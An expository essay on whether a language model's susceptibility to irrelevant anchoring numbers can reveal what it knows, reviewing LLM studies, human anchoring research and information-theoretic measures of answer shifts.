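# Using susceptibility to irrelevant cues to test what a language model knows

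## Irrelevant numbers and what a model knows

An irrelevant number in a prompt can change a language model's answer to the question that follows it. In one test, the model reads "The slot machine stopped on 64" and then has to give Mahatma Gandhi's age at his death. Another version replaces 64 with 79. On questions like this one, most of the models that researchers have tested shift towards lower answers after a low number and towards higher answers after a high one. Psychologists call this effect anchoring and the number an anchor.

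Someone who knows that Gandhi died at 78 can ignore a number from a slot machine when asked his age at death, while someone who only vaguely knows that he lived to be old might be expected to be influenced more. The same reasoning suggests a test for language models: add an irrelevant number to a question, measure how far the answers move, and treat a large movement as a sign that the model does not really know the answer. The test's main advantage is that it would need no answer key. It might identify answers that a model has made up, and perhaps also things that a model knows but does not say. Whether it can do either depends on what causes the movement, and few studies have examined that directly.

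In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which participants watched a wheel of fortune land on a number between 0 and 100. The participants first said whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of the United Nations' members, and then estimated the true figure. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got a 10, and 45 in the group that got a 65, although anyone who had watched the wheel spin had no reason to think the number meant anything. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Presumably few of them could have recalled the true percentage, but the experiment did not separate those who could from those who could not, so it does not show whether ignorance caused the effect.

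### Answers as probabilities

A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next fragment. A researcher can therefore check how probable each candidate answer is without having the model write one. Owusu and Feldman (2026) did this for the Gandhi question in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*. They scored nine candidate ages between 64 and 79 as continuations of the prompt, then rescaled the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

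The control prompt is the question without the anchor. Susceptibility is how far the model's answer, or its whole distribution over answers, moves from what the control prompt gives when the anchor is added. In an invented example, a model given the control prompt assigns a probability of 0.40 to 78, the right age, and 0.20 to 79. When the prompt includes the slot machine stopping on 79, these probabilities become 0.30 and 0.35, so the model's most probable answer switches from the right age to the anchor. A second model's probability for 78 drops from 0.95 to 0.93, which is also a shift, but nobody reading its answers would notice it.

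An irrelevant number can move a model's answer without making it less accurate. If a model favours 67 on the control prompt and the 79 pulls its answer upwards, the answer gets closer to the truth, but the model is just as susceptible as if the number had pulled it further away.

### Accuracy, confidence, stored information and resistance

Saying that a model knows Gandhi's age can mean that it gives the right age, that it puts most of its probability on one age, that it stores the information somewhere inside, or that it keeps its answer when something in the conversation pushes it toward a different one. People confuse these because they often occur together. The proposed test measures a version of the last one and tries to infer the others from it, so it matters how easily one can occur without the others.

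A model can give a right answer without confidence, that is, without concentrating much probability on one answer. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model asked to name the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, it sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong, so a single correct answer may be luck.

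The wrong answers here are what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are fluent claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. By arbitrary they mean "sensitive to irrelevant details such as random seed", where the seed is the number that fixes the element of chance in a model's choice of words. They distinguish confabulations from errors that a model makes consistently because it learned a common misconception, from lies in pursuit of a reward, and from systematic failures of reasoning. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* adds a cause to the definition, which is that the model answers without sufficient knowledge to support the answer. In the proposed test, the anchor is an irrelevant detail, so a wrong answer that changes with the slot machine's number nearly meets the first definition. Showing that missing knowledge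 caused the answer takes separate evidence.

A model can also assign a high probability to a wrong answer while holding the right one. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine of the same name. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.012, and in 1,000 sampled answers it never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses". The researchers then applied a probe, a small classifier trained to judge from a model's internal activations whether an answer is correct. The probe ranked both correct answers above all four wrong ones.

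Gekhman and colleagues define a model's knowledge of a question as the share of pairs, each made of a correct and an incorrect answer, in which the correct one gets the higher score. For the Volvo question, this share is 3 in 8 using the model's output probabilities and 8 in 8 using the probe. They say a model has hidden knowledge, meaning information it holds but does not express in its answers, when an internal score ranks answers clearly better than any score that can be computed from the outputs, over a whole set of questions.

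A harmless-looking change of prompt can make a model give a wrong answer to a question it previously answered correctly. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) counted a question as known if a model got it right in six tries out of six. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, originally answered that the national animal of Greenland is the polar bear. When a different prompt told it to be truthful and meticulously accurate, it answered "Arctic fox". Such changes made models answer between about 4 and 14 per cent of known questions incorrectly, depending on the model, the question set and the style of prompt.

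Resistance to pressure is another separate property. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, selected questions that a model answered correctly in two different wordings, then pressed a particular wrong answer on it for up to four turns. Llama 3.2 3B answered 313 of 1,500 questions correctly in both wordings and Qwen 3.5 9B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered 287, so by that measure the two were about equally well informed. Under pressure, Llama gave in on 300 of its 313 questions and Qwen on 159 of its 287. The pressure had not erased Llama's knowledge, since it answered 267 of those 300 questions correctly in a fresh conversation.

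A model's low confidence can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty, such as doubt about Gandhi's age, comes from a lack of knowledge and would disappear with more of it. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even with full knowledge, because the question has no single answer. A test in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) seems to involve more aleatoric than epistemic uncertainty. A model called Jev reads the sum of two dice and then sentences a shoplifter, and changing the sum changes the average sentence. Because no single sentence is correct, it is hard to see what missing fact the effect of the dice would reveal.

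### Kinds of cue

The slot machine and the dice produce irrelevant numbers. Researchers have also changed models' answers with other kinds of text, and the results do not all bear on the same question.

Irrelevant true text is the cue most similar to irrelevant numbers. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put short sentences before "The capital of Germany is" and measured the change in the logit of "Berlin", the model's raw score for the word before it converts scores into probabilities. "Computers are useful" lowered the logit by 1.1, and a longer sentence about computers performing mathematical simulations lowered it by 2.3.

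A false claim about the answer works differently from an irrelevant remark because it suggests a rival answer. "The capital of Germany is Munich" lowered the score of "Berlin" by 2.6 in the same comparison, hardly more than the remark about simulations did, so the size of a shift does not show what kind of cue caused it. The way the prompt introduces the falsehood also matters. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found that the model Minerva-7B answered as if a falsehood were true when the question took it for granted and asked about something else, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?", but not when the prompt asserted it openly and then asked for the truth. Some studies measure the effects of irrelevant and false cues separately. *When RAG Fails to Equalize* (2026), on factual questions about companies, reports separate rates at which correct answers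 turn wrong under irrelevant context and under incorrect context.

The last kind is a change to the question's own wording. *ShadowBench* (2026) replaces a person's name in a question with "the subject" and compares the results with those for the original name. It calls the name a "lexical anchor", but this anchor is neither a number nor irrelevant to the question. The truthfulness instruction in the Greenland polar bear example is similar to this kind of change, because it alters the terms on which the model answers.

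Only irrelevant numbers and irrelevant text test how a model responds to irrelevant cues. Neither should move the model's answer, whether or not it knows the correct one, because even someone with no idea of Gandhi's age learns nothing about it from a number on a slot machine. A false statement such as "The capital of Germany is Munich" is relevant, since it would settle the question if it were true. A model that moves towards it may be responding sensibly to a speaker who might know better, so the size of the movement is partly a measure of trust. Removing a name takes away information that anyone would need to find the answer, so a worse answer afterwards isn't evidence that the model was distracted.

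An anchoring number appears inside a sentence, and the remark about computers shows that a sentence can change an answer even without a number. Comparing answers to the anchored prompt with answers to the bare question therefore mixes the effect of the number with the effect of the sentence around it. To separate them, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, kept the slot-machine sentence in the control prompt and replaced the number with a string of X's of matching length. Any remaining difference in the answers should come from the number.

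### The inference and its converse

The reasoning behind the proposed test has three premises:

1. A cue shifts a model's answers more when the model's probability is less concentrated on one answer.
2. A less concentrated distribution reflects weaker knowledge.
3. Nothing else explains the shift.

So a large shift indicates weak knowledge.

The first premise concerns only the model's outputs, so anyone with access to the probabilities can check it. Owusu and Feldman found the pattern it describes. The shoplifter case is a problem for the second premise, because a spread-out distribution may reflect an open question. Simhi and colleagues list both gaps in knowledge and ambiguity in the question or the training data among the known sources of low certainty. They also allow for wrong answers in all four combinations of knowing or not knowing with high or low certainty.

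The third premise is the most demanding, and as worded a single counterexample defeats it. The irrelevant sentence "Computers are useful" seems to provide one. Kukreja and colleagues found that after this sentence, the model's support for the right answer dropped, but the information it attaches to the queried subject, here the word "Germany", was practically unchanged. Something other than a gap in the model's stored knowledge therefore caused the drop. A practical detector could rely on a weaker premise, that other causes exist but are rare or small enough that a large shift still raises the odds of weak knowledge. Experiments would need to measure how rare and how small those causes are.

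*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) reports an experiment that appears to strongly support the whole argument. Bose gave anchors to gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and computed an index on which 0 means that the anchors made no difference and 1 means that the estimates moved as far as the anchors did. The median was exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on invented quantities, which no model could know. Bose cautions that for an invented quantity the anchor is the only information in the prompt, so following it is arguably rational. The conclusion still holds here, since the model did lack the knowledge, but Bose's point suggests that a shift depends on how much the number looks like a hint as well as on what the model knows. The experiment also left out questions of graded difficulty, where a model knows something but not enough and a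 test would be most useful.

The three premises imply that a model with strong knowledge will shift little, but they don't imply the converse, that a small shift indicates knowledge. The first premise even counts against the converse, because it ties the shift to concentration regardless of whether the favoured answer is true. A model that has absorbed a popular misconception may put 0.95 on it, and an anchor should then move that model as little as one that has the fact right. Owusu and Feldman report that confidently wrong models do resist anchors about as well as accurate ones.

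Of the two proposed uses, flagging confabulated answers requires only the main inference, which treats a shift in the answer after an irrelevant number as a sign that the model does not know it. Finding hidden knowledge would require the converse, because it treats an answer that does not shift as a sign that the model knows something it has not said.

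## Knowledge and anchoring in people

Psychologists studied whether ignorance makes people easier to anchor decades before anyone tested this in language models. Knowing something about the quantity usually weakens an anchor's effect, but results vary, and in some of the best-known experiments anchors moved experts as much as beginners. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the researchers counted as knowledge.

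### Self-rated, tested and taught knowledge

Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996), in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, separated people by how much they knew, which the wheel-of-fortune experiment had not done, and used a number with even less connection to the question. They told 116 students that the study was like a quiz show and had them draw a slip of paper from a bag. In the anchoring groups the slip always read 1,930, while the control group drew a slip that let them skip the round. Some students then judged whether 1,930 was more or less than the number of countries in the United Nations, and others compared it with the number of physicians in the local phone book. All of them then estimated the number of UN countries, which was 159 at the time. The 1,930 raised the estimates of students who rated their knowledge as low, including those who had only compared it with the number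 of physicians. It did not raise the estimates of the more knowledgeable half, which were fairly accurate.

"Knowledge" here means what the students reported about themselves after giving their estimates. Wilson and colleagues combined ratings of knowledge and of confidence in the answer, because the two tended to go together. A student who was sure of a wrong number could therefore have counted as knowledgeable, so the result does not distinguish knowing the answer from feeling sure of it. Other studies link anchoring to confidence more directly. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) first collected estimates from people who saw no anchor, then used the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as anchors for a new group. For the length of the Mississippi, the anchors were 70 and 2,000 miles, and people who saw them gave median estimates of 300 and 1,500 miles respectively. Anchors had more effect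 on questions that people felt less confident about. Wilson and colleagues cite Chapman and Johnson (1994), who also found smaller effects among people who were more certain of their answers.

In the first of the four studies in *Knowledge matters* (Smith, Windschitl and Bruchmann, 2013), participants rated their own knowledge and took an objective test of it. Higher scores on either measure went with smaller anchoring effects. In the second study, people from the USA and India answered questions about both countries, and each group tended to resist anchors better on questions about its own. It is hard to explain this pattern by one group being more suggestible, since each group's resistance varied with the country it was asked about.

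The third study looked at differences within each person and again found that higher knowledge went with smaller effects. This rules out differences in character between people as the explanation, but not other things that might accompany knowledge, such as interest in a subject. To address this, the fourth study gave participants information meant to increase their knowledge, and the anchors then moved them less. It is the only one of the four that shows that knowledge causes the resistance.

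The introduction of the euro provided a natural version of the same comparison. *What have I just done?* describes a study by Mussweiler and Englich (2003) in which Germans estimated prices before and after the change of currency. Anchors had more effect on estimates in euros before the change, and more effect on estimates in marks several months after it. Few Germans can have forgotten within months what a mark was worth, so perhaps only knowledge that people use regularly protects them from anchoring.

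Some studies find no link between knowledge and resistance to anchoring. Smith (2011), in *Exploring the relationship between knowledge and anchoring effects*, reports three experiments in which participants studied relevant facts, such as country populations or the prices of new cars, and then resisted anchors better if the facts were of the right kind. A fourth study instead measured what participants already knew, and none of the knowledge measures predicted how far the anchors moved them. *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?* reports a survey in which scientists assessed papers they had cited. How well they said they knew a paper made no statistically significant difference to the effect of any of the four treatments.

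The survey result is easier to discount, because the quality of a paper isn't a figure that anyone can know. The null result in Smith's dissertation is a bigger problem for the proposed test, which also has to detect existing differences in knowledge without a lesson to widen them.

### Knowing the range and knowing the ranking

Brown and Siegler (1993) distinguished two kinds of knowledge about a set of quantities. Metric knowledge concerns their general size, such as the average and the range. Mapping knowledge concerns how the items compare, such as which of two countries has more people.

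Suppose two people estimate the population of Ghana, which is about 35 million. The first knows only the ranking: Ghana has more people than Togo and fewer than Kenya or Nigeria. After an anchor of 2 million, this person might guess 1 million for Togo, 3 million for Ghana, 5 million for Kenya and 15 million for Nigeria. After an anchor of 150 million, the guesses might be 50, 120, 180 and 400 million. Both lists are in the right order, so both are consistent with what this person knows. The second person cannot rank the four countries but knows that most African countries have fewer than 60 million people. This person might guess 20 million for Ghana after the low anchor and 40 million after the high one.

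Researchers often express errors like these as the base-10 logarithm of the estimate divided by the true value. An estimate ten times the true value scores 1, and an estimate a tenth of the true value scores −1. The first person's errors for Ghana are −1.07 and 0.54, which are 1.60 apart before rounding. The second person's are −0.24 and 0.06, only 0.30 apart. The gap between the two errors depends only on the ratio of the two estimates, because the true population cancels out. Calculating the size of the shift on one question therefore takes no answer key, as the proposed test requires.

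Smith predicted that only metric knowledge would protect people, and the one experiment in the dissertation that taught the two kinds separately supported this. In an experiment with this design, 106 students studied a list of 16 African countries. One group saw each country with its population. A second saw the names and the populations as two separate lists, with the names in random order, so they could learn the range but not which figure belonged to which country. A third saw the countries in order of population but without figures, and a fourth saw the capital cities. Each student then estimated six of the populations after an anchor of either 8 million or 70 million.

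The anchors affected the students who had seen the separate lists about as much as those who had seen the matched populations. Both groups were affected less than the students who had learned the ranking, who resisted the anchors no better than the students who had learned the capitals.

The students with the separate lists matter most for the proposed test. The experiment had not taught them any country's population, yet they resisted the anchors as well as students who had just studied the answers, even though their estimates were less accurate. A small shift may therefore mean only that a person has a good idea of the plausible range. The students with the separate lists also judged their own gains poorly, rating their knowledge of typical population sizes no higher than the ranking and capitals groups rated theirs.

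Knowledge of the range also reduces anchoring on new items. In a related experiment, 52 students spent two minutes studying either the populations or the capitals of 12 African countries. They then estimated populations after being given anchors of 2 million and 150 million, which the instructions described as random and arbitrary. The anchors had less effect on students who had studied populations, and the reduction was roughly as large for countries not on their list.

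In both experiments, students whose estimates were more accurate showed smaller anchoring effects. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers calculated accuracy from the same estimates that the anchors had influenced. When an anchor pulls a student's estimate away from the truth, the student scores as both more anchored and less accurate, so the calculation itself produces part of the association. The comparison between groups who had studied different lists does not have this problem.

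Even a little knowledge of what kind of thing a question is about can narrow the plausible range. In *Numeric judgments under uncertainty*, Mussweiler and Strack (2000) asked about Xiang Long, a fictitious target for which nobody could have known the right answer, and presented it in different contexts. The anchor influenced participants who believed that Xiang Long was a person less than those who did not know what kind of thing the name referred to. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) reduced anchoring by telling people whether the anchor was too high or too low. However, knowing the direction cannot be the whole benefit of metric knowledge, because in both experiments on African populations the difference between the groups remained when the researchers kept only the estimates on the correct side of the anchor.

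Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked business students to compare what they would pay for various items with the last two digits of their social security numbers. Students with higher digits offered more, but whatever their digits, they generally offered more for a keyboard than for a mouse. They seem to have known which item was worth more without knowing what either should cost. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) ran similar experiments but did not find that the digits affected offers. *Anchoring in economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies of what people would pay or accept for things, found a moderate effect overall, smaller than the early studies had reported.

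### What the experts knew

Northcraft and Neale (1987) had estate agents and undergraduates appraise a nearby house from a set of documents, and varied the listing price the documents gave. A higher listing price led to higher estimates, and it influenced experienced agents about as much as it influenced undergraduates. The agents presumably knew the usual range of local house prices, and this metric knowledge should have given them some protection. But none of them could have recalled the value of this particular house.

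The listing price was also poorly suited to testing resistance to irrelevant numbers. Wilson and colleagues point out that owners do not choose such prices at random and often base them on appraisals. The listing price is therefore evidence of a property's value, and a good agent might reasonably rely on it as much as a novice does. The result is weak evidence of how those agents would have responded to a number from a slot machine.

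Courts raise a similar difficulty. The chapter *Anchoring effect* describes a study by Englich and Mussweiler (2001) in which prosecutors' demands influenced the sentences that trial judges with an average of more than 15 years of experience chose. A prosecutor's demand is partisan, but it is still the opinion of someone who is supposed to have studied the case.

Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) ruled out that explanation by using dice. In one of their experiments, legal professionals threw a pair of dice, loaded to give a total of either 3 or 9, and then chose a sentence for a shoplifter. The average sentence was a little over five months after a 3 and nearly eight months after a 9. Across their work on hypothetical cases, experts and non-experts showed similar effects.

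These professionals knew the law, and probably what sentences similar offenders had received. But no single sentence was correct, just as in the version of this task given to the model Jev. Most of their uncertainty was therefore probably aleatoric, and the dice could influence a judge who found both five and eight months defensible. It is still surprising that expertise did not help at all, since it should narrow the range of defensible sentences.

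Neither the estate agents nor the lawyers knew the number they were asked for, so their susceptibility is consistent with the finding that people who know the number resist anchors. However, it contradicts the broader claim that expertise in a field protects people from anchors on every question within it.

### Small shifts in people who do not know

Ignorance doesn't always produce a large shift, so the absence of one isn't a reliable sign of knowledge. In another experiment, Wilson and colleagues asked students how many physicians the local phone book listed and excluded the few who claimed to know much about it. Every student outside the control group first copied down a supposedly random identification number, which was always between 1928 and 1935. Some then only checked the colour of the ink, and the number had a small effect on their estimates (a correlation of 0.16). Others compared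 the number with the quantity they were about to estimate, and the correlation was 0.48. The students were about equally ignorant, so the difference came from how they had handled the number.

In another experiment, copying seven numbers had no detectable effect on students' estimates of a cancer rate, while copying 35 numbers raised them. The students were mostly unaware of such effects. In the phone-book experiment, 79 per cent of those who had seen an identification number said it had not influenced them, but this group's average estimate was 322 physicians, compared with 221 in the control group.

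The size of the effect also depends on the kind of number. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, found a large average effect, a difference of 0.825 standard deviations between groups. The effect remained large after corrections for journals' tendency to publish positive results. But the evidence pointed to smaller effects, or none, for random numbers, for numbers on a different dimension from the question, and for numbers that people come across without comparing them with the answer. The slot machine's number in the Gandhi question is random, and nobody is asked to compare it with the answer. So the kind of anchor that in principle best suits the proposed test is among the least dependable in people, and a person who shows no shift may simply have ignored it.

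The way people give their answers can also affect anchoring. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues ran four studies with 898 participants to test the theory that people start from the anchor and stop adjusting too early. The theory implies that less time should leave estimates closer to the anchor, but time pressure had no such effect. In the two studies where participants answered on a visual scale or chose between two options, anchoring disappeared. Psychologists therefore do not yet agree on a mechanism that explains why knowledge protects people from anchoring when it does.

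### Whether a person has a stable susceptibility

These results are all averages over groups of people or sets of questions, but a diagnostic test has to draw a conclusion from an individual score. One way to check whether individual scores are meaningful is to see whether the people whose answers move most on one question also tend to move most on others. If they don't, a score from one handful of questions will not predict the score from another.

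In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024) combined 41 studies with 9,825 participants and calculated four common susceptibility scores where the data allowed. The average correlation between a person's scores on different questions was about 0.13. Psychologists usually want Cronbach's alpha, a measure of reliability that grows with the number of questions, to be at least 0.7. Reaching that level with such low correlations would take about 17 questions.

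*Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores* (Weber and Röseler, 2025) had 17 usable questions, on subjects from polar bears to moon landings. Each anchor was either 1.8 times the true value or the true value divided by 1.8. The anchors had a clear effect on 14 of the 17 questions, even though the researchers had explained anchoring to the 78 participants and asked them to resist it. The four susceptibility scores were too unreliable to measure individuals, as three had a reliability of zero and the fourth reached only 0.15.

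Some studies in the larger collection did find consistent scores, but these scores had another fault. If all the anchors in a test are too high, someone who habitually guesses high will land close to them every time and appear susceptible, so the score measures a habit of guessing high. Röseler and colleagues add that when the questions in a test resemble one another, consistent scores may reflect expertise in that task. Such scores would be poor measures of personality but might be better measures of knowledge. The researchers could not check this because none of the data sets contained estimates from experts.

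The lack of a general susceptibility to anchors could still fit the idea that shifts reveal knowledge. Someone who knows a lot about rivers and nothing about space flight should resist anchors on the first topic and follow them on the second, which would keep the correlation between questions low. *Bayes Factors show evidence against systematic relationships* found no consistent link between anchoring and five broad personality traits. It makes the similar point that a low estimate on one question and a high one on another may reflect different knowledge, different starting points or misplaced certainty.

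Weber and Röseler looked for signs of this by asking participants whether they had known, estimated or guessed each answer. They excluded the answers people said they had known, which should show the strongest protection from the anchor. For the rest, they compared the average distance from the anchor between guessers and estimators. Guessers stayed significantly closer to the anchor on only two questions, about the height of a German mountain and the sugar in a bottle of cola. Weber and Röseler conclude that prior knowledge does not explain the low reliability.

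Distance from the anchor is a doubtful measure of resistance, though. One question asked for the shortest distance between Russia and the USA (4 kilometres), with anchors of 2 and 7 kilometres. Both guessers and estimators gave answers that were, on average, more than 2,000 kilometres from the anchor. By this measure they resisted the anchor strongly, but they evidently didn't know how close Alaska is to Russia.

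A better measure would compare each estimate with what the same person would have said without the anchor, but people can't forget a question and answer it afresh. Teovanović, in *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect*, measured the effect within each person by having participants give an estimate, see the anchor, and then revise their estimate. The resulting scores are reliable. Röseler and colleagues left such studies out of their analysis. They argue that the first estimate becomes a second anchor, so the score shows how much weight people give to outside advice compared with their own opinion.

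## Measuring a shift, and why confident estimates shift less

Unlike a person, a language model starts afresh with every prompt, so its answer to the control prompt is what it would have said without the anchor. Researchers can express the difference between this answer and the anchored one as a number in several ways, which can give different results for which of two models shifted more.

Suppose the Gandhi question has only three candidate ages, 64, 72 and 78, and 78 is right. On the control prompt, a diffuse model gives these ages probabilities of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30, while a confident model gives them 0.02, 0.08 and 0.90. Suppose also that the irrelevant cue, a slot machine stopping on 64, adds 1 to the logit of 64 in both models and leaves the other two logits unchanged.

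A model converts logits to probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Adding 1 to a candidate's logit therefore multiplies its share by 2.718 before the division. In the diffuse model, the share of 64 grows from 0.30 to 0.815, and the three shares add up to 1.515. Dividing by that total gives probabilities of 0.54, 0.26 and 0.20. In the confident model, the share of 64 grows from 0.02 to only 0.054, and the new probabilities are 0.05, 0.08 and 0.87.

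### Measures of the estimate

The anchoring index is the difference between the typical estimates under a high and a low anchor, divided by the difference between the two anchors. Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, chose their anchors by percentile so they could compare questions with different units. On their Mississippi question, the median estimates were 1,200 miles apart and the anchors 1,930 miles apart, so the index is 0.62.

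For a language model, the index depends heavily on how we define the typical estimate. Suppose that a slot machine stopping on 78 adds 1 to the logit of 78, just as the low anchor did for 64. The diffuse model's most probable answer is then 64 after the low anchor and 78 after the high one, which gives an index of 1. The confident model's most probable answer is 78 both times, which gives an index of 0. If we instead use the expected value, which is the average of the candidates weighted by their probabilities, the index is 0.34 for the diffuse model and 0.06 for the confident one.

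Looking only at a model's most probable answer can hide a large change in its probabilities or exaggerate a modest one. *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a context that lowers the probability of an answer from 95 to 51 per cent without changing the model's top answer.

The index also compares the two anchored prompts only with each other, not with the control prompt, so it cannot show whether the low anchor, the high anchor or both shifted the answer. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* avoids this by following Teovanović's before-and-after procedure. The score is the distance the person moved towards the anchor, divided by the distance between the anchor and the first estimate. The paper prints the subtraction in the numerator in the wrong order, which would give movement towards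 the anchor a negative sign. Its analysis also excludes the 12.57 per cent of scores below 0 or above 1, which are the cases where people moved away from the anchor or overshot it.

Dividing the shift by the distance to the anchor can mislead when that distance is small. After the anchor of 64, the diffuse model scores 0.34 on this measure and the confident model 0.03. After the anchor of 78, the diffuse model again scores 0.34, but the confident model scores 0.61. The confident model's expected value was already 77.2, so a rise of less than half a year covered most of the remaining distance. A researcher who used only high anchors could conclude that the confident model was more susceptible.

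The change in expected value is a simpler measure. The anchor of 64 lowers the diffuse model's expected value by 2.5 years, from 71.4 to 68.9, and the confident model's by 0.4 years, from 77.2 to 76.8. To compare questions, Owusu and Feldman divide the change by the expected value on the control prompt, which gives 3.5 and 0.6 per cent here. The result then depends on where the scale starts. If the question asked for the year of Gandhi's death, the same 2.5-year change would be about 0.1 per cent. Owusu and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing by the range of the candidates instead.

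Neither version detects changes that cancel out. If something moved the diffuse model from (0.30, 0.40, 0.30) to (0.45, 0.05, 0.50), its most likely answer would become its least likely, but its expected value would still be 71.4.

### Measures of the whole distribution

Total variation distance does detect that change. It is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability across all candidates. The sum counts the probability that moved twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives, so halving it gives the amount that moved. After the anchor of 64, the distance is 0.24 for the diffuse model and 0.03 for the confident one.

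This measure ignores the direction of a shift and how far apart the numbers are. Moving 0.10 of probability from 78 to 77 counts as much as moving it from 78 to 64. Owusu and Feldman checked the measure against the change in expected value. The two had a correlation of 0.63, and 82.5 per cent of the shifts went towards the anchor. The exceptions came mostly from models that had been through instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. With low anchors, only 50 per cent of the shifts in one such model and 64 per cent in another went towards the anchor, where chance would give 50. Owusu and Feldman suggest that the measure may sometimes reflect general instability in the model's estimates.

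The number of candidates matters too. Three keep the arithmetic short, but an experiment needs more. Owusu and colleagues turned anchoring questions into multiple-choice questions with two to nine options. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B moved in the expected direction after both anchors on only 2 per cent of the questions when there were two options, compared with 66 per cent when there were nine. With two options, each anchor on average pushed the model's estimate the wrong way.

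Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed two measures from information theory. The persuasion score applies to one piece of context and one question. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the answer distributions with and without the context:

persuasion = sum over answers of p(answer with context) × ln [ p(answer with context) / p(answer without context) ]

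The score is 0 if the context changes nothing. Its unit is the nat, which is like the bit but uses the natural logarithm instead of base 2. If we treat each model's distribution under the control prompt as its distribution without context, the anchor of 64 scores 0.122 nats on the diffuse model and 0.019 nats on the confident one.

KL divergence gives most weight to answers that become much more probable than they were, so a confident model does not always score lower. If a cue raised the probability of 64 to 1 in both models, the KL divergence would be 1.2 nats for the diffuse model and 3.9 for the confident one, because the confident model initially gave 64 a much lower probability.

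A question's susceptibility score is the average persuasion score of many contexts, weighted by how common each context is. In Du and colleagues' formal definition, the distribution "without context" is the average of the answer distributions over all the contexts, not the model's answer to the bare question. With that baseline, susceptibility equals the mutual information between context and answer, which is how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the answer.

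### The entropy limit

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. To calculate it, one multiplies each probability by its natural logarithm, adds up the results and reverses the sign. With three candidates it ranges from 0, when one answer is certain, to 1.10 nats, when all three are equally likely. Mutual information is the difference between two entropies:

susceptibility = entropy of the average answer distribution − average entropy of the answer given each context

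Entropy is never negative, so the amount subtracted is at least 0, and susceptibility cannot exceed the entropy of the average answer distribution. If a model remains confident of one answer across the contexts, that entropy is low, so its susceptibility must also be low.

Suppose the slot machine is equally likely to stop on 64 and on 78. The diffuse model's susceptibility is then 0.082 nats, with a limit of 1.09, and the confident model's is 0.015 nats, with a limit of 0.34. Both are far below their limits because a push of 1 is mild.

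The limit depends on the model's average confidence across contexts, which can differ greatly from its confidence on the bare question. For example, a model might give 78 a probability of 0.90 on the bare question but adopt almost any answer a prompt claims. If a third of the contexts claim that Gandhi died at 64, a third at 72 and a third at 78, the model's average distribution is nearly even and its susceptibility can approach 1.10 nats, the highest possible score. Low entropy on the bare question guarantees a low score only when the contexts are too weak to overturn the model's answer, as irrelevant numbers usually are.

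Du and colleagues tested their measures on Pythia, a family of open models released in 2023 and small by current standards. They asked 122 kinds of question, such as what the capital of a place is, each about 50 real entities and 50 that GPT-4 had invented. The entities included the singer Adele and the invented "Udo König". For each kind of question they wrote 600 contexts, such as "The capital of X is Y", some emphatic and some negated. Only six of the 600 mentioned any given entity, so the scores average over a few claims about the entity and many about other things. None of the contexts was an anchor of the slot-machine kind.

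In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, real entities had significantly lower susceptibility than invented ones on 73 of the 122 kinds of question in open form and 61 in yes-or-no form. The smallest model showed no significant difference. Susceptibility also fell as the entity and its answer appeared together more often in the training text, but the correlation was weak (−0.23).

Rare pairs had both high and low scores, while common pairs seldom had high ones. Du and colleagues interpret this as stronger prior knowledge of familiar entities. But the entropy limit alone could produce much of the pattern if the model was more confident about entities that appeared often in its training data. Some rare pairs also had low scores, so it is risky to infer familiarity from a low score.

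Du and colleagues used only the model's probabilities for the first fragment of its answer, to save computation. They note that this signal is noisy when rival answers begin with the same fragment. For example, if a model writes numbers one digit at a time, 72 and 78 both begin with 7, so a shift from one to the other would not show up in the first fragment's probabilities.

Liu and colleagues later replaced the hundreds of contexts with a calculation of how sensitive the answer distribution is to tiny changes in the numbers that represent the question inside the model. This was about 70 times faster, and on open questions its rankings agreed fairly well with the original method's (a correlation of 0.76 for one Llama model). But it found well-known entities to be as susceptible as less frequent ones, which put the link between familiarity and susceptibility in doubt within a year, even for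 these models. Liu and colleagues say approximation error could explain the disagreement. Their method assumes that all tiny changes are equally likely, which they say has no theoretical motivation, and real contexts may change some of those numbers much more than others.

### Why an equal push moves a confident model less

In the worked example, the anchor had the same effect on both models' logits. The difference between 0.24 and 0.03 comes entirely from converting logits into probabilities.

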